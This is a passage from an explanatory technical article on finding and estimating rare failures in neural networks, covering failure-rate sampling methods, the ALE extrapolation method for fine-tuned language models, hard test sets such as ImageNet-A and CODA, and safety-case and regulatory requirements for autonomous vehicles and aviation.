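| CIFAR-10, 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

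According to its summary, the paper's method finds 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods, at a similar precision. The confidence version finds that many on the three most accurate networks, but only two to three times as many on the other two. Its estimates are less precise than those from random sampling on all five networks. On the 93.6% network, random sampling could have matched its precision with about 28 labels instead of 200. The combined version gives better estimates than random sampling on three networks, but finds only about two to nine times as many errors.

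*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), a later paper by DeepEST's developers, compared DeepEST with seven other methods on nine image classifiers and two networks that steer a car, using collections of 5,614 to 60,500 images. With 200 labels, DeepEST found the most errors in seven of nine combinations of image collection and warning sign. But it was also one of the two worst methods at estimating accuracy.

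A simpler method called SUPS had one of the two best compromises. It draws every image with a probability πᵢ proportional to its warning sign, such as one minus the network's confidence, and estimates the failure rate as

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

This is importance sampling from a finite collection, in which every image has an operational probability of 1/N. With confidence as its warning sign, SUPS found an average of 70 errors in 200 MNIST images, compared with 81 for DeepEST and 15 for random sampling. The most reliable method for estimation alone sorted the images into groups by warning sign and drew randomly from each group. Plain random sampling ranked among the best three methods in half of the comparisons of estimation error.

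Both studies are weak on images that the network gets wrong with high confidence. Suppose the network's average confidence across 10,000 images is 95%, and its confidence on one of them is 99.9%. Each SUPS draw has a 1 in 500,000 chance of selecting that image, so 200 draws will almost certainly miss it. But if SUPS does draw it and the network is wrong, this one error adds 25 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

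Guerriero and colleagues saw such jumps most often in another method, which first uses the warning sign to pick a group of images and then picks an image from that group. SUPS was more stable, but on one of the three CIFAR-100 networks its estimation error was larger with 800 labels than with 50, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include an image that the network confidently misclassifies.

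The estimates also apply only to the collection, and the researchers took their "operational" images from standard public datasets.

### Rare failures of language models

A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same prompt correctly thousands of times and then fail. Developers fine-tune models, or train them further, to make particular failures rarer, which makes the remaining failures harder to count. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation with no failures of one kind in 2,800 runs. By the 3/n bound, that result supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 930.

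Their main example is Qwen3-8B, an open model, which they fine-tuned to compare two secret codes securely. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the time such a test takes can leak information about the codes. Neither the original nor the fine-tuned model typically fails in 2,000 runs. Measuring their failure rates directly took a few hundred thousand runs.

ALE starts by making the failure common. At each step of an answer, it compares the probability of every possible next token u in the original model, p_M(u), with its probability in the fine-tuned model, p_N(u). It then samples from an exaggerated version of the original model:

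$$p_\alpha(u)\propto p_M(u)\left(\frac{p_M(u)}{p_N(u)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

This is the fine-tuned model at α = −1 and the original model at α = 0. Larger values of α push the model further from what it learned in fine-tuning. If an insecure token has a probability of 0.001 in the original model and 0.0001 in the fine-tuned model, its probability at α = 2 is about 0.09.

The method next finds a value of α at which failures are frequent but the logarithm of the failure rate still changes steadily with α. It needs no labels for this step, only a measure of how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's. In the example, this gave α = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 answers failed.

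Finally, ALE extrapolates back to the models of interest. Because it knows the token probabilities, it can calculate how quickly each failing answer would become less likely as α decreases. The average over the failures gives a slope s, and the estimated failure rate at another value β is

$$\hat P(\beta)=\hat P(\alpha^*)\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)s}$$

where α* is the value at which it collected the answers. If s were 1.5, the 12.1% failure rate at α = 4.5 would imply about 3 failures in 100,000 for the fine-tuned model. The extrapolation covers a long distance, so small errors in the slope matter. With a slope 10% steeper, the estimate would fall by more than half.

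Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 targets, each a version of the model with a coding task and a defined failure, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count. Each estimate used at most 1,024 labelled answers, plus unlabelled runs to choose α. The lowest failure rates were a few in 100,000. The researchers included only targets with at least five failures in the direct count, and a count of five could easily be off by a factor of two. They also used a single model, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code. Each estimate is therefore a failure rate for one prompt, so a developer who wanted the rate in use would have to average over the prompts that users send.

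The same batch also gives an importance sampling estimate, which ALE uses as a cross-check. On tasks that required one short expression, importance sampling and extrapolation were about equally accurate, with typical errors of around 35%. On longer functions, which can fail in several ways, importance sampling was sometimes far off. For one fine-tuned model, direct counting found 21 failures, a rate of about 1.2 in 10,000. The importance sampling estimate was 77 times too low, and the top of its interval was only 2% of the directly counted rate. None of the 21 failing programs had appeared among the amplified failures. The extrapolated estimate was 31% too high.

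In a separate test, the researchers moved the sampling point further from the original model. The typical importance sampling error stayed at about 33%, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At a nearby sampling point, a single answer had supplied 99% of the estimate, and the new batch did not include it.

Extrapolation does not completely remove the blind spot. One task was to convert a data file safely from one format to another. For two fine-tuned versions, every failing program in the direct counts used a safe method to read the file but did not handle one type of error. Amplification rarely or never produced such programs. The extrapolated estimate was 14% too low for one version and too low by a factor of eight for the other. The estimate is based on how quickly the amplified failures fade, so there is no particular reason to expect it to be accurate for other kinds of failure, and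 the better result may have been partly luck.

Yang and colleagues estimate the rates of much rarer events. They retrain a copy of the model to produce an event more often, while penalising it for moving too far from the original, and then weight the copy's answers by importance sampling. The penalty matters because an answer's weight is a product over all its tokens. If the copy makes each of 50 tokens just 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 117 times as likely.

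They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, using two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2. For their simplest type of event, at probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, counting the training it required. For events that rare on GPT-2, with 128 answers per estimate, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is imprecise, but a random sample of 128 answers would almost always contain no instance of the event.

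Most of these events were the appearance of a particular token, which the researchers chose because they could calculate its true probability independently. An estimate of how often an AI agent takes a harmful action would be much harder to check. Developers would also need a training signal that ranks answers by how close they are to the event, and the method would tend to miss any route to the event that the signal doesn't capture.

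### Which methods can reveal an unknown kind of failure

The methods need different things from the tester, and this limits what they can discover:

| Method | What the tester needs | New failures it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues' estimator | An operational profile to draw from, a way to run the agent, and records of weaker agents | New conditions that lead to a failure defined in advance |
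| DeepEST and the *DeepSample* methods | A large collection of operational data, a warning sign, and people to label the chosen inputs | Any wrong answer, if the warning sign or a random draw selects it |
| ALE | Two versions of a model with their token probabilities, and an automatic test for a failure named in advance | New forms of the named failure, if amplification produces them |

DeepEST and its successors are best suited to finding an unknown kind of failure, because a person labels each selected image and nobody has to describe the error beforehand. A million recorded frames would contain about 100 board-carriers. If the detector has low confidence in its output for these frames, a sampler that favours low confidence may well select one, and the label will reveal the miss. If the detector reports an empty road with high confidence, the sampler will avoid them. DeepEST would then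 depend on the roughly 40 of its 200 choices that it makes at random, which have a 0.4% chance of including a board-carrier.

Uesato and colleagues' estimator could show that the agent falls from a posture nobody had thought of, but it counts only falls and draws only from the profile it is given.

ALE is the least suited to this purpose. If fine-tuning made the code comparison secure but also led the model to omit another safety check, the automatic test would not count the omission, however common it became.

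## Retraining on found failures and collecting them into test sets

Developers can train the next version of a network on the failures they have found, or keep those failures as a test for later versions. Both are common, and both have limits that may not show in a single score.

### Retraining on fuzzed images

Vekariya and colleagues retrained their four image classifiers on the failures that their fuzzer had found. Each time, they used the failures from searches steered by one coverage criterion and then tested the network on failures from searches steered by the others. No image appeared in both groups. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out failures:

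| Collection | Before retraining | After retraining | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.7% | 89.4% | 86.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 7.1% | 68.6% | 61.5 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 1.1% | 77.9% | 76.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.4% | 85.4% | 85.1 |

The average gain is 77.5 points, but the original network was bound to score close to zero because the fuzzer had selected inputs that this network got wrong. A fairer baseline would be a second network trained on the same original data from a different random start, which would probably make somewhat different mistakes and score higher without retraining on failures.

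The small average fall of 0.37 points on the ordinary test sets combines a rise of more than 3.6 points on CIFAR-100 with a fall of 2.0 to 3.1 points on traffic signs, depending on the criterion. (Elsewhere the paper gives 2.35 points as the largest fall.)

The retrained networks made roughly eight to eleven times as many errors on ordinary traffic signs as the original network, which mislabelled 38 of the 12,631 test images. A fall in accuracy of 2.0 points adds about 250 errors, and a fall of 3.1 points adds about 390. Vekariya and colleagues suspect that the original network was already close to overfitting and therefore sensitive to any change in its weights.

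Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the operational profile. Suppose a share φ of the signs in use resemble the fuzzer's failures and the rest resemble the ordinary test set. With a gain of 76.8 points on the former and a loss of 2.35 points on the latter, retraining lowers the failure rate only if

$$76.8\,\varphi>2.35\,(1-\varphi)\;\Rightarrow\;\varphi>3\%$$

The results of retraining also depend on which failures are used. Most of the failures found with TensorFuzz's selection method came from a few starting images. On CIFAR-100, retraining on them raised accuracy on held-out failures by only about 24 points, compared with 84 for Equalized Sampling. It also lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set by 42.8 points, from 74% to about 31%.

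### How far the improvement reaches

The held-out failures came from different searches, but those searches started from the same photographs and applied the same kinds of alteration. With Equalized Sampling, 99.4% of the CIFAR-100 starting images led to at least one failure. A held-out picture of a bicycle in fog was therefore probably similar to training images made from the same photograph. The result is good evidence that the networks learned to handle these alterations, but weaker evidence about how they would perform on new photographs. The test did not cover other kinds of alteration.

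The ordinary test set is not fully independent either, because the fuzzer started from the test images that the original network labelled correctly. Retraining on altered copies of these images helps the network keep labelling the originals correctly, so the accuracy loss on new photographs could be larger than 0.37 points. The rise on CIFAR-100 is more convincing because it has to come from the 2,600 test images that the original network got wrong, none of which the fuzzer started from.

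Other experiments suggest that improvements carry over only partly, or not at all, to failures of a different kind. When Zhang and colleagues retrained networks on one cluster of similar errors, the networks improved much less on other clusters than on held-out errors from the same cluster. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected 7,500 unaltered photographs that a standard classifier, ResNet-50, gets wrong, and named the collection ImageNet-A. A newly trained ResNet-50 labelled 2.17% of the photographs correctly. After further training on 80% of them, it still labelled less than 2% of the remaining 20% correctly.

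These photographs do not share starting images, and the network gets them wrong for many different reasons, which may be why training on some of them did not help with the others. There were also far fewer of them than fuzzed images, with about 30 per class in the training part.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested methods that train networks on artificially altered images. One replaces the textures in training photographs with textures from paintings. It makes networks much more resistant to synthetic corruptions such as noise, but it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points. Training on adversarial examples lowered accuracy to 1.68%. The best of these methods, which pastes part of one picture into another, reached 7.3%. A developer who sees a large gain on artificial fog can't assume a similar gain on unaltered photographs. Retraining the pedestrian detector on foggy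 frames might fix many failures in fog without helping it detect people carrying boards.

### An early result

Researchers have retrained networks on the output of a search since at least 2017, when Pei and colleagues added 100 images found by DeepXplore to the 60,000 training images of three small digit classifiers. They then trained each classifier for five more passes through the data. Accuracy improved by 1% to 3% more than when they added 100 random or adversarial images instead.

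They labelled the new images by majority vote among the networks, so retraining can spread a mistake that most of them share.

Pei and colleagues also used failures to find mislabelled training data. They changed the labels of 30% of the 9s in a training set to 1, then trained one network on this set and another on the correct one. DeepXplore generated images that the correctly trained network classified as 9 and the other classified as 1. The researchers then looked up the training images most similar to these and identified 95.6% of the mislabelled ones. When bad labels cause a failure, correcting them fixes the problem more directly than adding new examples.

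### Why developers cannot patch a network

Changing a neural network's weights to correct its output on one input can cause errors on others, because the network uses the same weights for many different inputs. In an ordinary program that handles one type of invoice wrongly, a programmer can often add a few lines that run only for that type.

A very small detector shows how this happens. It checks for two features: h is 1 if the frame shows a head and shoulders, and l is 1 if it shows a pair of legs. Otherwise they are 0. It reports a pedestrian if the score

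$$s=3h+l-2$$

is above zero. An ordinary pedestrian scores 2. A person whose head and upper body are behind a board scores −1, so the detector misses them. Training on this frame raises the numbers that contributed to its score, which are the weight on l and the constant. If both rise by 0.6, the rule becomes

$$s=3h+1.6\,l-1.4$$

and the person with the board scores 0.2. The detector now finds them. But a billboard on two posts, which the detector mistakes for legs, has the same features and also goes from −1 to 0.2. The car would now brake for billboards.

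For a linear rule like this one, a training step of size η on an input with features x changes the score of another input x′ by

$$\Delta s(x')=\eta\;x\cdot x'$$

where the features include a constant 1. The product is 2 for the person with the board and the billboard, and 1 for the person and an empty road, whose score rises only from −2 to −1.4. Training on a failure therefore has most effect on inputs that look similar to the network, whether or not they should have the same label.

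A larger network can learn another feature, such as shoes, that separates people from billboards, but it needs examples of both. Developers can reduce the risk by mixing the failures with ordinary training data, including images that resemble the failures but have a different label. They still have to retest the whole network because they can't predict which inputs the new weights will affect.

### Failures that no longer count as evidence

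Once a failing input is in the training data, the network can get it right by memorising it. Suppose the developers photograph 20 people carrying boards, ten frames each, and train the detector on all 200 frames. If it then gets all 200 right, this shows that it has learned those frames, but not how it would handle a twenty-first person.

The developers can instead keep five of the people out of training. If the detector finds all five, they have only weak independent evidence, because a detector that misses 45% of such people would still find all five about 5% of the time. To support a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence, they would need 29 people and no misses. They have to split the data by person rather than by frame, or the held-out frames will closely resemble frames in the training data, as the fuzzed images did. If the detector misses one of the five and the developers add that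 person to the training data, they need a new person for the next test.

The developers still need a fresh sample from the operational profile to learn how often the retrained detector fails in use. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023), in *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, proposed a repeating cycle based on the inputs a network receives in use. Automatic checks give a running estimate of accuracy, which takes less effort but is less accurate than the estimate from a sample labeled by people. Developers then use what they have observed to retrain the network before the next round. The researchers described their results as preliminary.

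### Photographs that defeat a classifier

Developers can also leave the failures out of training and publish them as a test set, as with the well-known ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues limited it to 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any mistake would be glaring. Confusing a Persian cat with a candle reveals more about a classifier's faults than confusing two similar breeds of terrier.

Their work on dragonflies shows how they filtered the images:

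1. They downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist, a website where users post and label pictures of wildlife.
2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted a photograph if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925.
3. They allowed each particular confusion to appear at most 15 times, which left 1,452.
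4. They picked 80 by hand that were clear and showed only one of the classes.

A different network, DenseNet-121, labelled only about 2% of the finished set correctly, although classifiers usually score at least 90% on ordinary images of the same classes. The researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%. While sorting tens of thousands of candidates, they also noticed error patterns that an accuracy score does not show. For example, networks often labelled a hummingbird feeder as a hummingbird, and they labelled different frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel.

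### Rare objects on the road

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a comparable set for driving. An object counts as a corner case if it blocks or is about to block a possible path of the car, and is either outside the usual categories, such as cars and pedestrians, or an unusual example of one. An object can meet this definition even if a detector finds it.

Most of the scenes in CODA came from ONCE, a collection of a million road scenes recorded in China. A program grouped the points measured by the car's laser scanner into objects, then removed background such as buildings and trees, along with anything that an existing detector recognised as a common object. This eliminated nearly 90% of the scenes. People checked the rest and kept 1,057, or about 1 in 100. They selected the other scenes from two smaller collections, bringing CODA to 1,500 scenes with 5,937 labelled objects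 in 34 classes.

Li and colleagues scored detectors by average recall, the share of labelled objects a detector finds, averaged over looser and stricter rules for how well its box must fit the object. The best detector scored 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on data like its training data. Some of its low score came from badly fitting boxes, since it found 23.2% of the objects under the loosest rule. In a separate test, two methods for learning from very few examples received one example of each of the 34 classes and scored only 4.2% and 4.5%, even when they did not have to name the object.

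### How a hard test set becomes a benchmark

Once the set of images is fixed, the result is again a test accuracy averaged over a labelled collection, this time of unusually hard images. It depends on how many of each kind the collectors included. Most of the objects in CODA are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment. A detector that found all of these but missed every dog would still find more than half the objects.

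The score also depends on the network that did the filtering. If network A filters the images so that only its own errors remain, the accuracy of another network B on the result is

$$1-\frac{P(A\text{ and }B\text{ both wrong})}{P(A\text{ wrong})}$$

Suppose networks A and B are each wrong on 10% of ordinary images, and both are wrong on the same 8%. On a test set filtered to keep only the images A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 20%. If the set kept only the images B gets wrong, the scores would be reversed, although the two networks are equally accurate on ordinary images.

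Such sets are more widely useful when different networks share the same weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues found that every network they tested did badly on ImageNet-A, including vision transformers, which are designed quite differently from ResNet-50. The best transformer scored 28.2%. In CODA, Li and colleagues noticed that the same detector scored 10.2% on the ONCE scenes but 12.8% on the whole set, which they took as a sign that their automatic selection had produced harder cases. Different roads and objects could also explain some of the gap, because the other scenes came from Germany and Singapore.

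Hard sets also become easier over time. The model in *Perception Encoder* (2025), trained on 5.4 billion captioned images, scores 92.6% on ImageNet-A, above the estimated human score. It scores 85.4% on ordinary ImageNet images, partly because it must choose among 1,000 classes there, some of them very similar. For medium-sized models, *DINOv3* (2025) reports ImageNet-A scores of 85.4% for its own model and 84.3% for Google's SigLIP 2.

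The method in *Training-Free Open-Ended Object Detection and Segmentation via Attention as Prompts* (2024) reached an average recall of 40.1% on CODA by combining existing models without further training. *MR-MLLM* (2024) points to a likely reason for such gains. Detectors pre-trained on very large sets of captioned images can recognise many objects that are missing from driving data, and they do far better on CODA than conventional detectors. For example, a detector trained on web images has probably seen strollers, which may be new to one trained only on traffic.

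Much of this progress is probably real, but developers also use the hard sets to guide their work. *Perception Encoder* tracks ImageNet-A while varying the number of captioned videos in training, and reports that more videos raised the score by 1.6 points. If developers repeatedly keep the changes that raise a score, it can rise faster than accuracy on new photographs of the same difficulty, even if nobody trains on the test images. Some do train on material from such sets. *VLM-C4L* (2025), which describes a method for continually updating a detector, takes 2,509 fog images and 1,202 glare images from CODA as its corner cases. (This is more than the original 1,500 scenes, so they presumably come from a later, larger release.)

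### A fixed set or a fresh search

Like any accuracy benchmark, a fixed hard test set lets laboratories compare their networks on the same images, unlike a fresh search for failures. It can also reveal differences between networks that score about the same on ordinary images. For example, the smallest versions of SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder score 78.2% and 78.4% on ordinary ImageNet images but 55.0% and 62.4% on ImageNet-A.

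A test set also takes most of its work up front. Graduate students spent several months building ImageNet-A and a companion set, but anyone can now run a network on ImageNet-A's 7,500 images with little effort. A search for failures needs less preparation, but developers have to repeat it for each new version of the network, and often have to check the labels again.

A fixed test set cannot reveal a kind of failure that it does not contain. Developers can still use it to check that an old fault has not returned, much as programmers rerun old tests after every change. A fresh search can find new failures, but only those that its starting images and alterations allow. If the developers retrain the pedestrian detector on fog and blur and rerun the same fuzzer, it will probably find fewer failures. That would suggest progress on fog and blur, but the detector could still miss people carrying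 boards as often as before. To find those failures, the developers would have to change the search, for example by starting from new road recordings or by adding objects that partly hide a pedestrian.

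## What safety standards and regulators ask for

The developers of the pedestrian detector now have a test accuracy, a list of fixed failures and some simulator results. Before the car can go on the road, they have to convince an outsider, such as a regulator or an independent assessor, that it is safe enough. Most of the rules require the manufacturer to present a safety argument with evidence for each part, but set no minimum accuracy.

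### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article by the law firm Sidley on new UN rules, contrasts this approach with prescribing a single performance metric.

The argument starts from a broad claim, for example that a car driving in a certain city in daylight will not injure pedestrians more often than a stated target allows. The manufacturer divides this into narrower claims until a test result, a calculation or an inspection can support each one. For the pedestrian detector, part of the safety case might look like this:

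| Claim | Test result offered as evidence | What still needs an argument |
|---|---|---|
| The new detector is at least as good as the old one | Accuracy of both on the same test set | That the test set contains the situations that matter |
| It misses pedestrians in use no more often than the target allows | Operational testing or importance sampling | That the operational profile is right |
| The car brakes in time once the detector has found someone | Simulated drives and track tests | That the simulator's results carry over to the road |
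| The developers have dealt with the dangerous situations they know of | Failure search, then tests on failures kept out of retraining | That the search could have found the others |
| New faults will come to light early | Reports from cars in use | That someone will notice the faults and report them |

Strong evidence for one claim does not make up for missing evidence for another. For example, fixing ten thousand failures would not show that the operational profile is right.

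The claims in a safety case also depend on each other. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes earlier work on pedestrian detection that treats a performance claim as a contract, in which the component guarantees a certain performance as long as its inputs meet stated assumptions. If the detector's guarantee covers only daylight, another part of the safety case has to show that the car will not drive itself at night.

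### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 is an international standard for road-vehicle hazards that arise without a malfunction. The detector's fault is a hazard of this kind, because the camera, the computer and the software all work as designed when the car fails to see a person behind a board. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous:

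| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crossing in clear daylight, whom the detector finds in every test | A pedestrian in front of a low sun, whom the developers know the detector may miss |
| Unknown | A person on stilts, whom nobody has tested but the detector would find | A person carrying a large board |

A failure search moves scenarios from the bottom row of the table to the top row. If a tester photographs people carrying boards, that scenario becomes a known hazard. The developers can retrain the detector, or keep the car away from places where such people are common, and then test whether the scenario has become safe. A scenario's place in the table applies only to one version of the system. A new release can make a familiar, harmless scenario hazardous, as happened with Waymo's cars and stopped school buses.

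No list can show how much risk remains in the unknown hazardous group, so the manufacturer needs a separate argument to bound it, which random testing can provide. If a car meets 30,000 pedestrians, drawn independently from the operational profile, and has no failure of an unlisted kind, the 3/n bound puts the rate of such failures below 1 in 10,000 encounters with 95% confidence. This bound covers all unlisted kinds of failure together, so testers don't need to identify them in advance.

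If new kinds of failure do turn up, the developers can use an estimate named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

$$P(\text{next encounter brings a new kind of failure})\approx\frac{N_1}{n}$$

where N₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once in n random encounters. Suppose 50,000 encounters produced nine kinds of failure, four of them only once. The estimate is then 4 in 50,000. Kinds that a failure search found do not count towards N₁, because the search did not draw its inputs at random.

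A manufacturer can also try to limit the harm from unknown scenarios while the car is driving. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a simulated line of vehicles that read traffic signs. The monitor compares incoming images with the training images and passes a warning to a probabilistic model, which also uses speed and following distance. If the images are too unfamiliar, the vehicle switches to a more cautious mode. This could help with a sign unlike any in the training data, but it would help less with errors on images similar to the training data.

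### Standards, laws and drafts

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including safety requirements for AI components, the quality and completeness of data, and the evidence for a safety argument. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case and does not set a pass mark. Like ISO 21448, both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

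The EU AI Act legally requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

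Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers rare situations only in general terms, requiring systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their environment. It is more specific about attacks, listing adversarial examples among the threats that providers should address where appropriate. A network that outlines tumours in scans could have a correctly declared accuracy of 99% and still miss every tumour of one rare type. The resilience requirement might cover that fault, but the declared figure would not reveal it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

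The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market by then generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly.

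The Act leaves cars and aircraft to the laws of their own sectors, which are to include corresponding requirements later, so Article 15 does not apply directly to the pedestrian detector. The 2026 regulation added machinery to this group and requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules for AI safety components.

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). The rules consist of two texts, one of which is a draft regulation, No. 185, under which countries would approve vehicles. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object,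 so it cannot bind anyone before the end of January 2027. It will not bind countries that object or give notice that they will not yet apply it.

The other text is a global technical regulation. It has no direct legal force, but countries may write it into their own law, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains. It requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, run a safety management system and keep monitoring their vehicles after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs also records that, at a meeting in March, a co-chair of the drafting group said both texts relied more on such measures than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

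The UN rules require a driving system to pose no unreasonable risk and to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Testing a car against this standard requires deciding how often such a human would crash on the same roads.

In aviation, as Pai explains, a safety assessment sets an upper limit on the probability of each dangerous event, and the limit is lower for more severe events. For a "minor" event, such as a slight reduction in safety margins, the limit is 1 in 1,000 flight hours. Engineers then divide each limit among the parts of the system, traditionally only the hardware. For software, the established guidance calls for a more rigorous development process where an error would do more harm, and deliberately avoids failure probabilities.

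A 2024 concept paper from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed connecting the limits to the performance of learned models but, as Pai points out, did not explain how. Industry committees were still working on their own machine learning standard in 2025.

| Text | Is it binding? | Does it name a numerical target? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Only if a law or contract requires it | No general accuracy or failure rate |
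| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028, but not directly for cars and aircraft | No; the provider declares its own accuracy |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not before the end of January 2027, and then only in countries that apply it | No |
| UN global technical regulation | Only through national law | No |
| EASA concept paper | No | It proposes linking model performance to the numerical limits for aircraft systems |

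### From a system target to a miss rate

Published safety cases for machine learning seldom explain how a model's required performance follows from the target for the whole system. Pai works through the example of a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign.

The system has to recognise the sign early enough for the aircraft to stop. At its top taxiing speed of 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking. If the camera can pick out the sign from 85 metres away, the system has 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to recognise it. In that time the network examines 12 images, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six.

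The target comes down to the network in four steps:

1. A missing warning counts as a minor event, because pilots also watch for signs themselves. The limit is 1 in 1,000 flight hours.
2. An earlier analysis of the ways the warning could fail gave missed signs a budget of 4 in 10,000 flights. Halving this, on the assumption of two signs per four-hour flight, leaves 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation.
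3. The system misses a sign if the network misses it in seven or more of the 12 images. If each image has the same miss probability p, and the misses are independent, the requirement is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^{\,i}(1-p)^{12-i}<0.0002$$

4. The two sides are equal at p ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. The sum is then about 0.00005, a quarter of the limit.

A system that must catch 99.98% of signs can therefore use a network that finds them in only 90% of images. This figure depends on the rest of the design, such as how many detections the system needs to confirm a sign. The same formula would allow a miss rate of about 17% if the system needed five detections, and about 8% if it needed seven. The calculation leaves out false warnings, which a lower threshold may increase, and Pai accepts that the requirements are too optimistic for this reason.

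Pai also works out how many test images the developers need. The measured miss rate should be within ε = 0.012 of the true one, which is half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1. With a probability of at most δ = 0.001 of a larger error, a general inequality gives

$$n\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\approx 26{,}393$$

This figure is conservative because the inequality holds for any distribution. The usual large-sample formula would give about 6,800. Both calculations require the images to be independent.

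The weak point is the assumption in step 3. Consecutive images of one sign are very similar, so a network that misses the sign in one will often miss it in the next. In the extreme case, the network would miss 10% of signs in all 12 of their images and find the rest in every image. Its miss rate per image would still be 10%, but the system would also miss 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

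A much smaller group of signs is enough to break the limit. Suppose snow half covers 1 sign in 1,000, and the network misses those signs in every image. The share of images in which it finds a sign falls by about 0.1 percentage points, which a tester would hardly notice. But the system now misses at least 1 sign in 1,000, five times as many as the limit allows.

Pai recognises that the images are not independent. He argues that the calculation only sets the requirements, and that developers must then check the finished system on realistic image sequences. That check has to include the original target of 2 in 10,000, since a network can meet the 90% requirement and still miss the target. By the 3/n bound, showing that the system meets the target takes 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a miss. A target a thousand times stricter would take 15 million.

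To cover rare situations, Pai recommends including abnormal and extreme inputs in the description of the operating conditions and in the distribution of test inputs. Failures on them would then count towards the same error rate as ordinary failures. This would stop developers from dismissing a snow-covered sign as out of scope, but failures on the sign would still count only in proportion to how often it occurs.

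### Whether fixed failures are evidence of safety

Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector add to their safety case a list of 500 failures that they found by search and fixed. An assessor could see the list as evidence that the car is safe, or only as evidence that the developers have worked hard.

The best argument for giving weight to a list of fixed failures comes from aviation, where software guidance has long relied on a rigorous process for finding and correcting errors, without requiring a failure probability. A list of 500 fixed failures is a record of such a process. Some of those failures may have been so rare and dangerous that random testing would never have found them before the car went on sale. The safety management system in the UN rules is based on similar reasoning, that a manufacturer that reliably finds and corrects faults is more likely to correct the next one.

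The opposing argument is that the list covers only failures that are gone, while safety depends on those that remain. A long list can come from a good search or from a bad detector. The comparison with ordinary software is also limited, because retraining a network can introduce new failures.

Both sides could agree on the value of the list if they knew how likely the search was to find a fault that was there. Before a final search of the retrained detector, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that one more serious failure region exists. If the search would find such a region with probability D but finds nothing, the chance that the region exists falls to

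$$\frac{0.5\,(1-D)}{0.5\,(1-D)+0.5}=\frac{1-D}{2-D}$$

This is 9% with D = 0.9 and 47% with D = 0.1, so in the second case the assessor has learned almost nothing from the search. The formula does not include the number of failures on the earlier list, although a search that has already found many different kinds of failure may justify a higher D.

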